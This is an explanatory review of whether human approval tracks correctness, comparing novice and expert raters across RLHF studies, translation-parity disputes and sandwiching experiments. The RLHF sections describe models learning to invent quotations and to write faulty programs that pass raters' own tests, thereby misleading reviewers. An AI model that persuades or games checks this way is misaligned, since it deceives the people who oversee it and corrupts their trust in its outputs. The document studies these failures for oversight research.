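# Comparing novice, intermediate and expert raters to find where approval and correctness diverge

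## Approval, correctness and the ability to check

Comparing raters of different expertise can show whether an AI model's answers are becoming more accurate or only more convincing. Novice, intermediate and expert raters judge the same outputs, and researchers compare their verdicts with a separately verified record of which outputs are correct. If novices approve wrong answers that experts reject, ratings from the general public overstate the model's quality, and a developer who trains on those ratings may be teaching the model to persuade. No published study appears to have run the whole comparison, with three levels of expertise, verified answers and a series of model releases, but studies of translation, question answering, programming, medicine, emotional support and fiction have run parts of it.

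### Why developers use human approval

Many goals are hard to write as a formula, but people can often recognise success when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train software agents that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. The agents had no access to the score. Instead, non-experts watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

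Language poses the same difficulty more often. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish with a request for the name of the president of the United States. The president's name can be checked against an answer key, but the poem can only be judged by someone's preference. Lambert adds that relying on raters is practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is true of poems and backflips, but much less obviously true of a proof or a diagnosis, where a reader may need nearly as much knowledge to spot a mistake as to avoid making it.

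Developers also use approval to compare finished models. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for one or declare a tie. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and depending on the product, the company uses these votes to train later models or only to measure current ones. Both kinds of vote record the user's approval, but the user may have had no way to check the answer.

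### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human ratings scores highly. Lambert outlines three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already respond to questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to one prompt and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings and gives any answer a single number. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

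The standard way to train the reward model is to minimise, over all the comparisons,

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the rater chose, y₀ the answer the rater rejected, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression gets smaller as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. It has no term for correctness, so if raters regularly choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one, the reward model will score fluent wrong answers higher, and the expression will not count this as an error. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in such data is often incorrect. It only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

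*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey separate from Lambert's book, treats ratings as noisy observations of a hidden measure of quality. Random noise averages out over thousands of ratings, but a mistake that most raters share remains, and collecting more ratings from the same kind of people only reinforces it in the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts too far from its starting point. The penalty limits how much training can exploit the reward model's errors, but it doesn't identify which scores are wrong.

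RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For problems whose answers can be checked automatically, especially in mathematics, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the reward on the check rather than on a rater's opinion. AI models also supply much of the preference data. Still, Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People remain the natural source of judgement for advice, explanation and writing, which have no automatic check.

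### How an answer that only looks right earns a reward

The problem appeared in the earliest experiments. One of OpenAI's robots was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping to the person watching the clip. The training procedure worked as designed. People approved of clips that looked like grasping, and the robot produced more of them. The researchers left the learning algorithm alone and solved the problem by making the clips easier for people to check. They added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

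There are many ways for a written answer to win approval without being correct. Lambert lists several biases in preference data that pass easily into the trained model: a preference for long answers, for certain formatting, and for answers that agree with or flatter the rater (*sycophancy*). Length bias is fairly easy to detect and correct for, but sycophancy is harder because it reflects something in the raters that their written instructions seldom cover. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with time-limited raters, distinguishes correctness, human ratings and the reward used in training. Training raises the reward directly, but it raises correctness and ratings only as far as they move with the reward. Ratings are much more likely than correctness to rise with the reward, because the reward model was learned from them.

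### The terms

*Approval* is a rater's judgement that an output is correct or good, or the share of outputs judged that way. *Correctness* is whether an output is right according to a reference that does not depend on the raters under study, such as an answer key or tests for a computer program. The *approval–correctness gap* is the share of outputs approved minus the share that are correct.

Raters asked whether an answer is "correct or good" may be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, observe that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Two groups can therefore give different ratings while agreeing on every fact, and a rater who calls a kind but mistaken answer "good" may have noticed the mistake. Some ratings may not express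 a settled opinion, since in PRISM, one of the preference datasets the paper examined, about 20% of pairs of closely similar prompts drew scores at least 15 points apart. Asking raters whether an answer is correct gives the cleanest comparison with correctness, and results from studies that asked about quality or preference need more caution.

*Checking ability* is how well a rater can tell correct from incorrect outputs in a given domain, with given time and tools. It can vary for the same person. A heart surgeon is a poor judge of a French contract, and a programmer who can run the code will catch bugs they would miss by only reading it. A *rater level* is a group of raters with similar checking ability: novice, intermediate or expert.

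The *true approval rate*, written h, is the share of correct outputs that raters at a given level approve. The *false approval rate*, written f, is the share of incorrect outputs that they approve. Some papers, including that of Wen and colleagues, call f the false positive rate. The difference h − f is a simple measure of checking ability. It equals 1 for a rater who never errs and 0 for one whose approval is unrelated to correctness.

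### The approval identity

Let c be the model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. Some of the approval it receives comes from correct outputs and the rest from incorrect ones, so total approval A is

A = hc + f(1 − c)

Subtracting c gives the gap:

A − c = f(1 − c) − (1 − h)c

The gap is thus the share of outputs that are wrong and approved, minus the share that are right and rejected.

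Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right (c = 0.5). Raters at every level approve 90% of the correct answers (h = 0.9), but the false approval rate is 0.5 for novices, 0.3 for intermediates and 0.1 for experts.

| Rater level | Correct answers approved (of 50) | Incorrect answers approved (of 50) | Approval | Gap | Answers misjudged (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 45 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 30 |
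| Intermediate | 45 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Expert | 45 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |

An observer who relied on novice approval would estimate the model's accuracy at 70%. The experts' approval rate matches the model's actual accuracy because the five wrong answers they approve offset the five right ones they reject. A rater who ignored the answers and tossed a coin would, on average, approve 25 of the correct answers and 25 of the incorrect ones, which also gives an approval rate of 0.50 and a gap of zero.

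The gap also depends on how difficult the questions are. If the same model gets 90% right on an easier set and the novices' two rates stay the same, their approval is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the gap is −0.04. The novices then seem slightly too strict, although they still approve half of the wrong answers. For both reasons, a study should report f alongside the gap, and preferably h as well.

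### The early-warning hypothesis

The hypothesis behind comparing rater levels is that approval of wrong answers should rise first among novices, while experts still catch the errors. The reasoning is that training rewards approval, and approval is easiest to gain where checking is weakest. A developer who saw this rise would have a warning before wrong answers became persuasive enough to get past the experts too.

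RLHF rewards approval almost by definition, but a particular model's training may not have done so. The developer may have drawn most of the reward from automatic checks, or the reward model may predict human approval poorly. In the second case, the reward rises during training, but human raters approve of the new outputs no more than before. (Heavily over-trained models sometimes produce repetitive or nonsensical text that scores well and that nobody likes.) Either finding would break the chain at its first step, so whatever happened to novice approval would need another explanation.

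The claim about easy gains in approval follows partly from the identity. With h and f fixed, a rise in accuracy lifts approval by h − f times that rise. In the example this factor is 0.4 for novices and 0.8 for experts, so ten more correct answers in every hundred would add 4 points to novice approval and 8 points to expert approval. At unchanged accuracy, the same gains would require the false approval rate, f, to rise by 8 points among novices and 16 among experts. A given rise in accuracy therefore adds half as much to novice approval as to expert approval, while a given rise in f adds the same amount to both. The arithmetic doesn't show how difficult each change is to achieve by training, and for many tasks making answers correct is probably easier than making wrong ones convincing. It would count against the claim if accuracy fully accounted for a rise in approval, with f flat at the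 rater levels where approval rose, or if false approval grew just as fast on answers that are easy to check as on answers that are hard to check.

The prediction that false approval rises first among novices would be contradicted if the rate rose at every level together, or among experts first. This could plausibly happen. According to Lambert, professional workforces now generate the preference data for the most popular models. If these raters check answers better than the general public does, training reinforces the mistakes they miss more than the mistakes only the public would miss. Novices might also approve almost every wrong answer from the start, which would leave their rate little room to rise.

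A high false approval rate among novices is not evidence for the hypothesis by itself. Novices are poor at checking by definition, so they would approve many wrong answers even from a model that was not trained on human ratings. Because the hypothesis concerns a change, testing it requires measuring more than one release of a model.

### Sandwiching

Using groups of unequal expertise to study one model is an established idea in AI safety research. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed it under the name *sandwiching*, with health advice as the motivating example. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been trained on so much medical text that it seemed capable of giving better advice than a sick person would get from strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it tended to imitate a random internet user, and people who knew less about illness than the model did had no clear way to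 tell whether it was giving the best advice it could.

She suggested picking a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one of her examples, people fluent in both English and French train a translation model, and researchers then try to match the result using people fluent in only one of the languages. In others, people who cannot program oversee a coding model, and people who know little economics or physics oversee a model that answers long questions about those subjects.

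Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded, and experts then judge whether they are right. Keeping the experts out until the end imitates a future in which a model outperforms every available expert and nobody can check its work.

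Their first trial was a simpler version of the full design, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, for which participants had five minutes. On MMLU, participants alone and the model alone each scored 57%, while participants working with the model scored 75%. On QuALITY, participants alone scored 49%, the model alone 59%, and the two together 77%.

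Access to a fallible model made non-experts more accurate, but it also made them more confident, and some of that confidence was misplaced. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On questions where the participants' combined vote reached the highest certainty the scale allowed, the chosen answer was wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims from the model that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew little about the subject themselves. The errors persisted even though participants learned the correct answer after each question, which users of a real system rarely would.

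Each task had five participants, one of whom did far better without help than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues left these two people out of the results because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. A comparison of rater levels would keep them as a separate group and measure how many of the model's confident mistakes they accepted.

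## Machine translation: professional translators and non-translators judge the same output

Machine translation is the earliest well-documented case in which experts and non-experts judged the same machine output and reached different verdicts. In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. They based this claim on ratings by non-experts, and within months other researchers had asked professional translators to judge the same translations.

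### The claim of human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) said a system reaches parity if the scores people give its translations show no statistically significant difference from the scores they give human translations of the same sentences. The sentences came from the 2017 test set of WMT, an annual conference that runs a competition for translation systems. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Deliberately damaged translations were mixed in to identify workers who weren't paying attention.

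Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional human translations 68.5, while Google Translate scored 54.1. Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity didn't mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects. When they checked 500 of the system's translations themselves, they found incorrect words in 7.6% and missing words in 5.5%.

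Under this definition, failing to find a difference counts as parity, so raters who miss errors make parity easier to reach. Raters who moved the slider at random would find parity between any two systems.

### The repeat with professional translators

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable*, repeated the evaluation with five raters. Two were professional Chinese–English translators, and three were language-technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers with advanced English but no translation qualifications. They rated 49 news documents (503 sentences) in their original order, except for one non-professional who stopped after 18 documents. For each sentence, they ranked the professional human translation, Microsoft's and Google's from best to worst, with ties allowed. They could also see the Chinese sentences just before and after.

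A statistical method called TrueSkill turned the rankings into one score per translation, with higher scores for translations that won more of their comparisons. These are the results for the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese:

| Translation | Professionals | Non-professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's, a statistically significant difference. The non-professionals rated it 0.38 points higher, which was not significant, so their ratings would still have met the 2018 definition of parity.

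The non-professionals also agreed with each other less than the professionals did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which combines this experiment with several others, reports a kappa of 0.254 for the professionals and 0.13 for the non-professionals on the first 18 documents. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, so even the professionals often disagreed. Over all 49 documents, Toral and colleagues found a smaller difference, with 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the two non-professionals who finished.

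The score gap between Microsoft and Google was 31% smaller among non-professionals than among professionals, and the gap between the human translation and Microsoft was 63% smaller. Inconsistent rankings alone should shrink both gaps by roughly the same proportion. These unequal reductions suggest that the non-professionals had particular trouble with the finer distinction between the human translation and Microsoft's, although five raters are too few to settle it.

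A separate count of errors supports the professionals' verdict. A bilingual researcher on the 2020 paper checked both translations of 150 sentences without knowing which was which, and found at least one error in 81 of the human translations and 118 of Microsoft's.

The non-professionals were lenient towards human mistakes too. One human translation of a notice about an event at a Los Angeles library misspelt the city's name and dropped the word "downtown". Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's version, while two of the three non-professionals judged the two equally good. Toral and colleagues took this as a sign that non-experts tolerate errors in general, whether a person or a machine makes them.

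Castilho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2017, when they compared crowd workers with professional translators in a project on translating online course material from English into 11 languages. By Toral and colleagues' account, the crowd workers scored the machine output higher for fluency and accuracy than the professionals did in every language, and they changed very little when asked to correct it. Castilho and colleagues suggested that the workers lacked the knowledge to notice subtle errors and tended to accept a translation that was hard to fix, a habit that has as much to do with effort as with skill.

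### Missing context and translated source texts

The original evaluation had two other flaws that favoured the machine, whoever the raters were. One was that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had started out as English news, which WMT's organisers had translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and therefore easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues pooled the judgements of all five raters, the human translation scored clearly higher on sentences originally written in Chinese (1.94 against 1.20). Microsoft's system scored slightly higher on those originally written in English (1.06 against 0.77), but the difference was not significant.

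They then reanalyzed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. On sentences originally written in Chinese, those workers had scored the human translations an average of about 5 points out of 100 higher than the machine's, a significant difference. The easier half of the test had hidden this difference when all the sentences were analyzed together.

The crowd workers had also judged each sentence alone, in random order. Läubli and colleagues tested how much this mattered by asking professional translators to choose between the human translation and Microsoft's, both for isolated sentences and for whole articles. On isolated sentences, the professionals judged the machine translation more accurate 49.5% of the time and the human translation 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. On whole articles, they favoured the human translation 52% to 37%, a significant difference.

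Microsoft's system translated an article in the set about a Hong Kong festival, calling it the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees both sentences will notice that something is wrong, but one who judges only the fluency of the second has little reason to object.

Expertise was therefore only part of the reason for the parity result, since professionals also failed to find an accuracy difference when they lacked context. It still had its own effect in the 2018 repeat, where the rankings in the table came from texts originally written in Chinese and both groups saw the same neighbouring sentences. However, one of the two professionals was a native English speaker and none of the non-professionals was, so some of the difference between the groups could come from their command of English rather than from training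 in translation.

### The WMT 2019 claims

In 2019, the organisers of WMT began using only texts originally written in the source language and showing sentences in document order, but they kept crowd workers and translation-technology researchers as raters. Three more claims followed, two of parity (German–English and English–Russian) and one of superhuman performance (English–German).

In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) tested these claims with eight translators and six non-translators. This time the non-translators were native speakers of the target language. Everyone could consult the whole source document.

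For English–German, non-translators preferred the machine translation to the human one, 42.3% to 36.7%, while translators slightly preferred the human one, 36.9% to 34.9%. Neither difference was significant, so the claim of superhuman performance failed but parity held for both groups. Expertise made no visible difference for English–Russian, where both groups significantly preferred the human translation, by 42.3% to 34.4% among translators and 45.5% to 35.8% among non-translators.

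The split was widest for German–English. Two translators preferred the better of two human translations to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%. A non-translator preferred the machine's to that human translation by 66% to 19%. With only one non-translator, a difference in expertise can't be distinguished from a difference in taste. The expertise effect is clear in one of the three language pairs, faint in another and absent in the third.

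### Crowd scores and professional error counts

The largest comparison, Google's *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), covered ten translations of each of two WMT 2020 test sets, some human and some machine. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. A different group of professionals read whole documents and marked the errors in every segment (roughly a sentence). Most major errors counted for 5 points and most minor ones for 1.

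Half of the English–German translations are shown here, with the difference between the two groups' scores worked out from the published averages:

| English–German translation | Crowd | Professionals | Difference | Error points per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrased) | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
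| Tohoku, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 2.02 |
| Online-A, weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 | 2.99 |

Crowd workers and professionals nearly agree about the best human translation, but their scores move further apart as the errors increase. Greater generosity alone would not explain this, because it would raise the crowd's scores by about the same amount in every row. The five translations left out of the table closely fit the same pattern. In Chinese–English, crowd scores exceeded professional scores by about 0.75 for the human translations and by 0.94 to 1.13 for the machine translations. The crowd gave its highest score to a machine translation that ranked seventh on the error count.

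The crowd gave too little credit to good output as well as too much to bad, in the terms of the approval identity. Linguists produced Human P by rephrasing an existing translation as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine, but the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to compare with the original.

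These data have two weaknesses. The flat crowd scores could come from workers who couldn't see the errors or from workers who didn't look for them and simply clicked 5 for everything. The error counts come from professional translators, whose shared training may partly explain why other professionals' ratings match the counts so well.

### Who rates translations now

WMT has since moved to professionals. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that professional annotators judged translations of whole documents in the 2025 competition. For most language pairs, they marked the faulty passages and then scored the translation from 0 to 100, a method called error span annotation. For two language pairs, they used the more detailed error classification that Freitag and colleagues had used. Professionals are expensive, so they don't judge every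 system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that 36 teams entered and that the organisers typically chose 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. The organisers ranked the rest using only automatic metrics.

Some research groups select raters even more narrowly. The annotators in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) were professional translators whose regular work includes marking translation errors.

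Annotators hired for an official evaluation may miss most of the errors. Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, used nearly the same error-marking procedure as WMT but set stricter qualification requirements for annotators. Their annotators found 3.34 errors per segment, against 0.65 for WMT's, and spent a median of 2.46 minutes on each segment, against 34 seconds. The researchers conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the procedure. However, the comparison doesn't separate skill from time, and anyone who spends four times as long on a segment is likely to find more errors in it.

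Automatic evaluators may take over some of this work. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents several evaluators built on language models and reports that the strongest locates errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost.

### What translation adds to the early-warning hypothesis

The history seems at first to fit the hypothesis. Non-experts rated machine and human translations as equal while professionals could still tell them apart. Läubli and colleagues recount that studies of older and weaker systems had found that crowd workers could evaluate translations reliably, with combined ratings very similar to those of the people who built the systems. This seems to have stopped being true as the systems improved.

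But Microsoft trained its system on millions of sentences with existing human translations, not on anyone's approval. Training made those translations more probable and also used signals from other automatic models. The researchers compared versions with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, and crowd workers scored the output only after training had ended. Because the system was never rewarded for pleasing raters, it had no opportunity to learn how to persuade them, so the difference between the groups must have another cause.

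Improving a translation system could by itself raise false approval rates and widen the gap between novices and experts, because developers tend to fix obvious errors before subtle ones. Suppose a system mistranslates 40 sentences out of 100, 20 with obvious errors and 20 with subtle ones. Everyone catches the obvious errors, but novices approve 16 of the subtle ones and experts approve 4, so the false approval rate is 16/40, or 0.40, for novices and 4/40, or 0.10, for experts. If the next release corrects 15 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, both groups approve the same bad sentences as before, but their rates rise to 16/25, or 0.64, for novices and 4/25, or 0.16, for experts.

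The novices' rate has gone up by 24 points and the experts' by 6, although the new system is better than its predecessor and no more persuasive. This resembles the warning sign that the hypothesis describes, so a rise in false approval among novices is weak evidence of persuasion unless the errors in the two releases are equally hard to spot. A study would also need to rule out other explanations, such as haste or a different idea of quality.

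The translation studies also lack some measurements needed to test the hypothesis. Their raters scored or ranked translations rather than accepting or rejecting them, so a false approval rate can't be calculated. None of the studies had the same groups of raters judge successive releases of one system. Comparing scores from separate evaluations wouldn't solve this, because a translation's score depends partly on which other translations the raters see alongside it. Hassan and colleagues declined to compare raw scores across their own evaluation campaigns for that reason.

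## An RLHF experiment with one level of rater, and its failed replication

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing, which the translation studies did not. They trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge the answers before and after. After training, raters approved many more wrong answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question-answering models had lacked most of the information they needed to answer correctly. When they supplied it in one version of the experiment, accuracy rose after training.

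### The tasks and the rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, the reading test from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching trial. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model chose an answer and argued for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of that problem's tests, 34 on average.

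The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning to increase this initial model's reward. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. A task-specific one learned to predict people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, and a general one learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.

There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule that imitated their raters. In a pilot study, the raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple. The rule therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). Correctness, measured by the full set of tests, correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

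### The raters and the questions

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They kept 35 after a practice round, dropping people who were too inaccurate or who simply agreed with the model. All 35 were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. These raters had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. For the programming task, the researchers kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. These raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

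Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the initial or the trained model, and no rater saw the same question twice.

Each task had 250 questions. On 200 of them, the initial and trained models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers reweighted the results to match how often each case occurred overall.

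They calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could change because the trained model got a different set of questions wrong, as in the example of the translation system that lost its obvious errors. The rule works especially well for the reading task. Each question has only two options, so two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, and any difference in approval comes from the argument. In the programming task, two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different errors, so the rule doesn't rule out the error itself as a cause of the difference in approval.

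### Approval rose without accuracy

Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with all three rewards:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

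The two reading rows start from the same initial model but have different initial false approval rates. The rates probably differ because each trained model got different questions wrong, which changed which questions counted.

The error rate E includes both kinds of mistake, wrong outputs approved and right outputs rejected, so E = f(1 − c) + (1 − h)c. Adding this to the approval identity gives

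A + E = c + 2f(1 − c)

If accuracy c stays the same, the share of outputs that are wrong and approved must rise by half the combined rise in A and E. For the task-specific reward, that is (6.0 + 15.6)/2, or 10.8 points. Total approval rose by 6.0 points, so the share of outputs that are correct and approved must have fallen by 4.8. For the general reward, wrong outputs accounted for 8.4 of the 9.4 points of added approval. For programming, they accounted for essentially all 14.3. These figures are approximate because accuracy moved slightly, but nearly all the approval the models gained was for wrong outputs.

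Raters judging answers from the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because it rests on only ten raters.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change either. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

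### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both the initial and the trained reading models made up evidence, but the initial model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one question about open-access publishing, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics to support the wrong answer, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

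Raters typically thought of three to five tests for a program. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of them, while the initial model's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one case where both models' programs were wrong, only the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests, although it passed 26.8% of the official tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely more on testing.

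Raters often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these. On a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema-goers, the rater spotted such a mistake in the initial model's program. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't have that kind of mistake and passed all five of the rater's tests.

Wen and colleagues tried to replace the raters with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

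### The control trained on correctness

The researchers also trained models with rewards only for correct answers or programs that passed every test, and had people rate the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy went up, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than it had under the imitation rewards.

This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning itself was the cause. But in the reading task, the control changed the accuracy of the reward and also stopped rewarding the argument. The researchers found that the resulting explanations were generally unconvincing, which led raters to mark themselves unsure. Rewarding both correct answers and good arguments might have produced more persuasive mistakes. The programming control is easier to interpret because there was no separate argument to reward. In that control, raters' confidence became better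 matched to whether the programs worked.

### What three levels of rater would have added

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study raters of varying ability, and suggest testing both less and more capable people. Their raters were competent, but the reading group had only three minutes for a passage that would take a typical reader about fifteen. That left time only to search for the relevant lines.

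Showing the same programs to non-programmers and expert competitive programmers, as well as to these students, could have revealed whose judgement the training had exploited. The training reward copied the students' own testing habits, so it may have affected their judgement most. Non-programmers, who could judge only by appearance, might have approved many wrong programs even before the training. Experts who tried very large or unusual inputs might have caught most of the wrong programs that got past the students. False approval would then have risen most in the middle group, contrary to the early-warning hypothesis. Some of the students had competitive programming experience, but there are no separate results for them.

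On the reading task, the rater levels could differ only in how much time they have. The people who set the QuALITY answer key had no time limit, so a similar group could serve as the experts. If training raised the false approval rate of the three-minute raters but not of the experts, the model would be exploiting the time limit. If both rates rose, the model would have found arguments that mislead careful readers too.

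Even with three levels of rater, an experiment would need ratings at several points during training, not just two measurements, to show which group's false approval rose first.

### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll intended to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model. As expected, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

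They traced this to the code, which cut off each passage after at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full passages, which suggests that it could interpret them, but this doesn't directly test how accurately it identified what was missing.

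The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the passage. They couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so the model being trained wasn't penalised for inventing them. That model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the best remaining strategy was to guess and make the guess sound well supported.

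Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The limit on programs may have encouraged the model to write denser code, which would partly explain why raters found its programs hard to read.

### The corrected experiment

In their corrected version, the critics gave both models the full passage, so they had to switch from Llama 2 to Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original experiment it chose first and then argued for its choice. The reward model's new instructions identified the quotations that matched the passage word for word.

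Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it. In the original, it went from about 52% to about 50%. The critics' training curve, a separate measurement, goes from 36% to 70%. The critics concluded that reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better, had disappeared.

Several things had changed at once, so they also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but went back to shortened passages and a reward model with missing information. Accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, but they saw no reward hacking there either. The comparison is strong evidence that access to the passage drove the gain in accuracy. It fits less well with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since the hacking didn't return when they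 withheld that information. The new model or the new instructions must have played some part.

This result is also hard to interpret because they defined reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down. A model that starts near chance on a two-option task has little accuracy to lose. Their definition also excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported with human raters.

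Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings. They argued that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can be expected to exploit people, which is also the original paper's explanation of the effect. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the corrected model's remaining mistakes. That model was 72% accurate, and nobody has measured how convincing its wrong answers were. Training could have made the model more accurate and its errors more persuasive.

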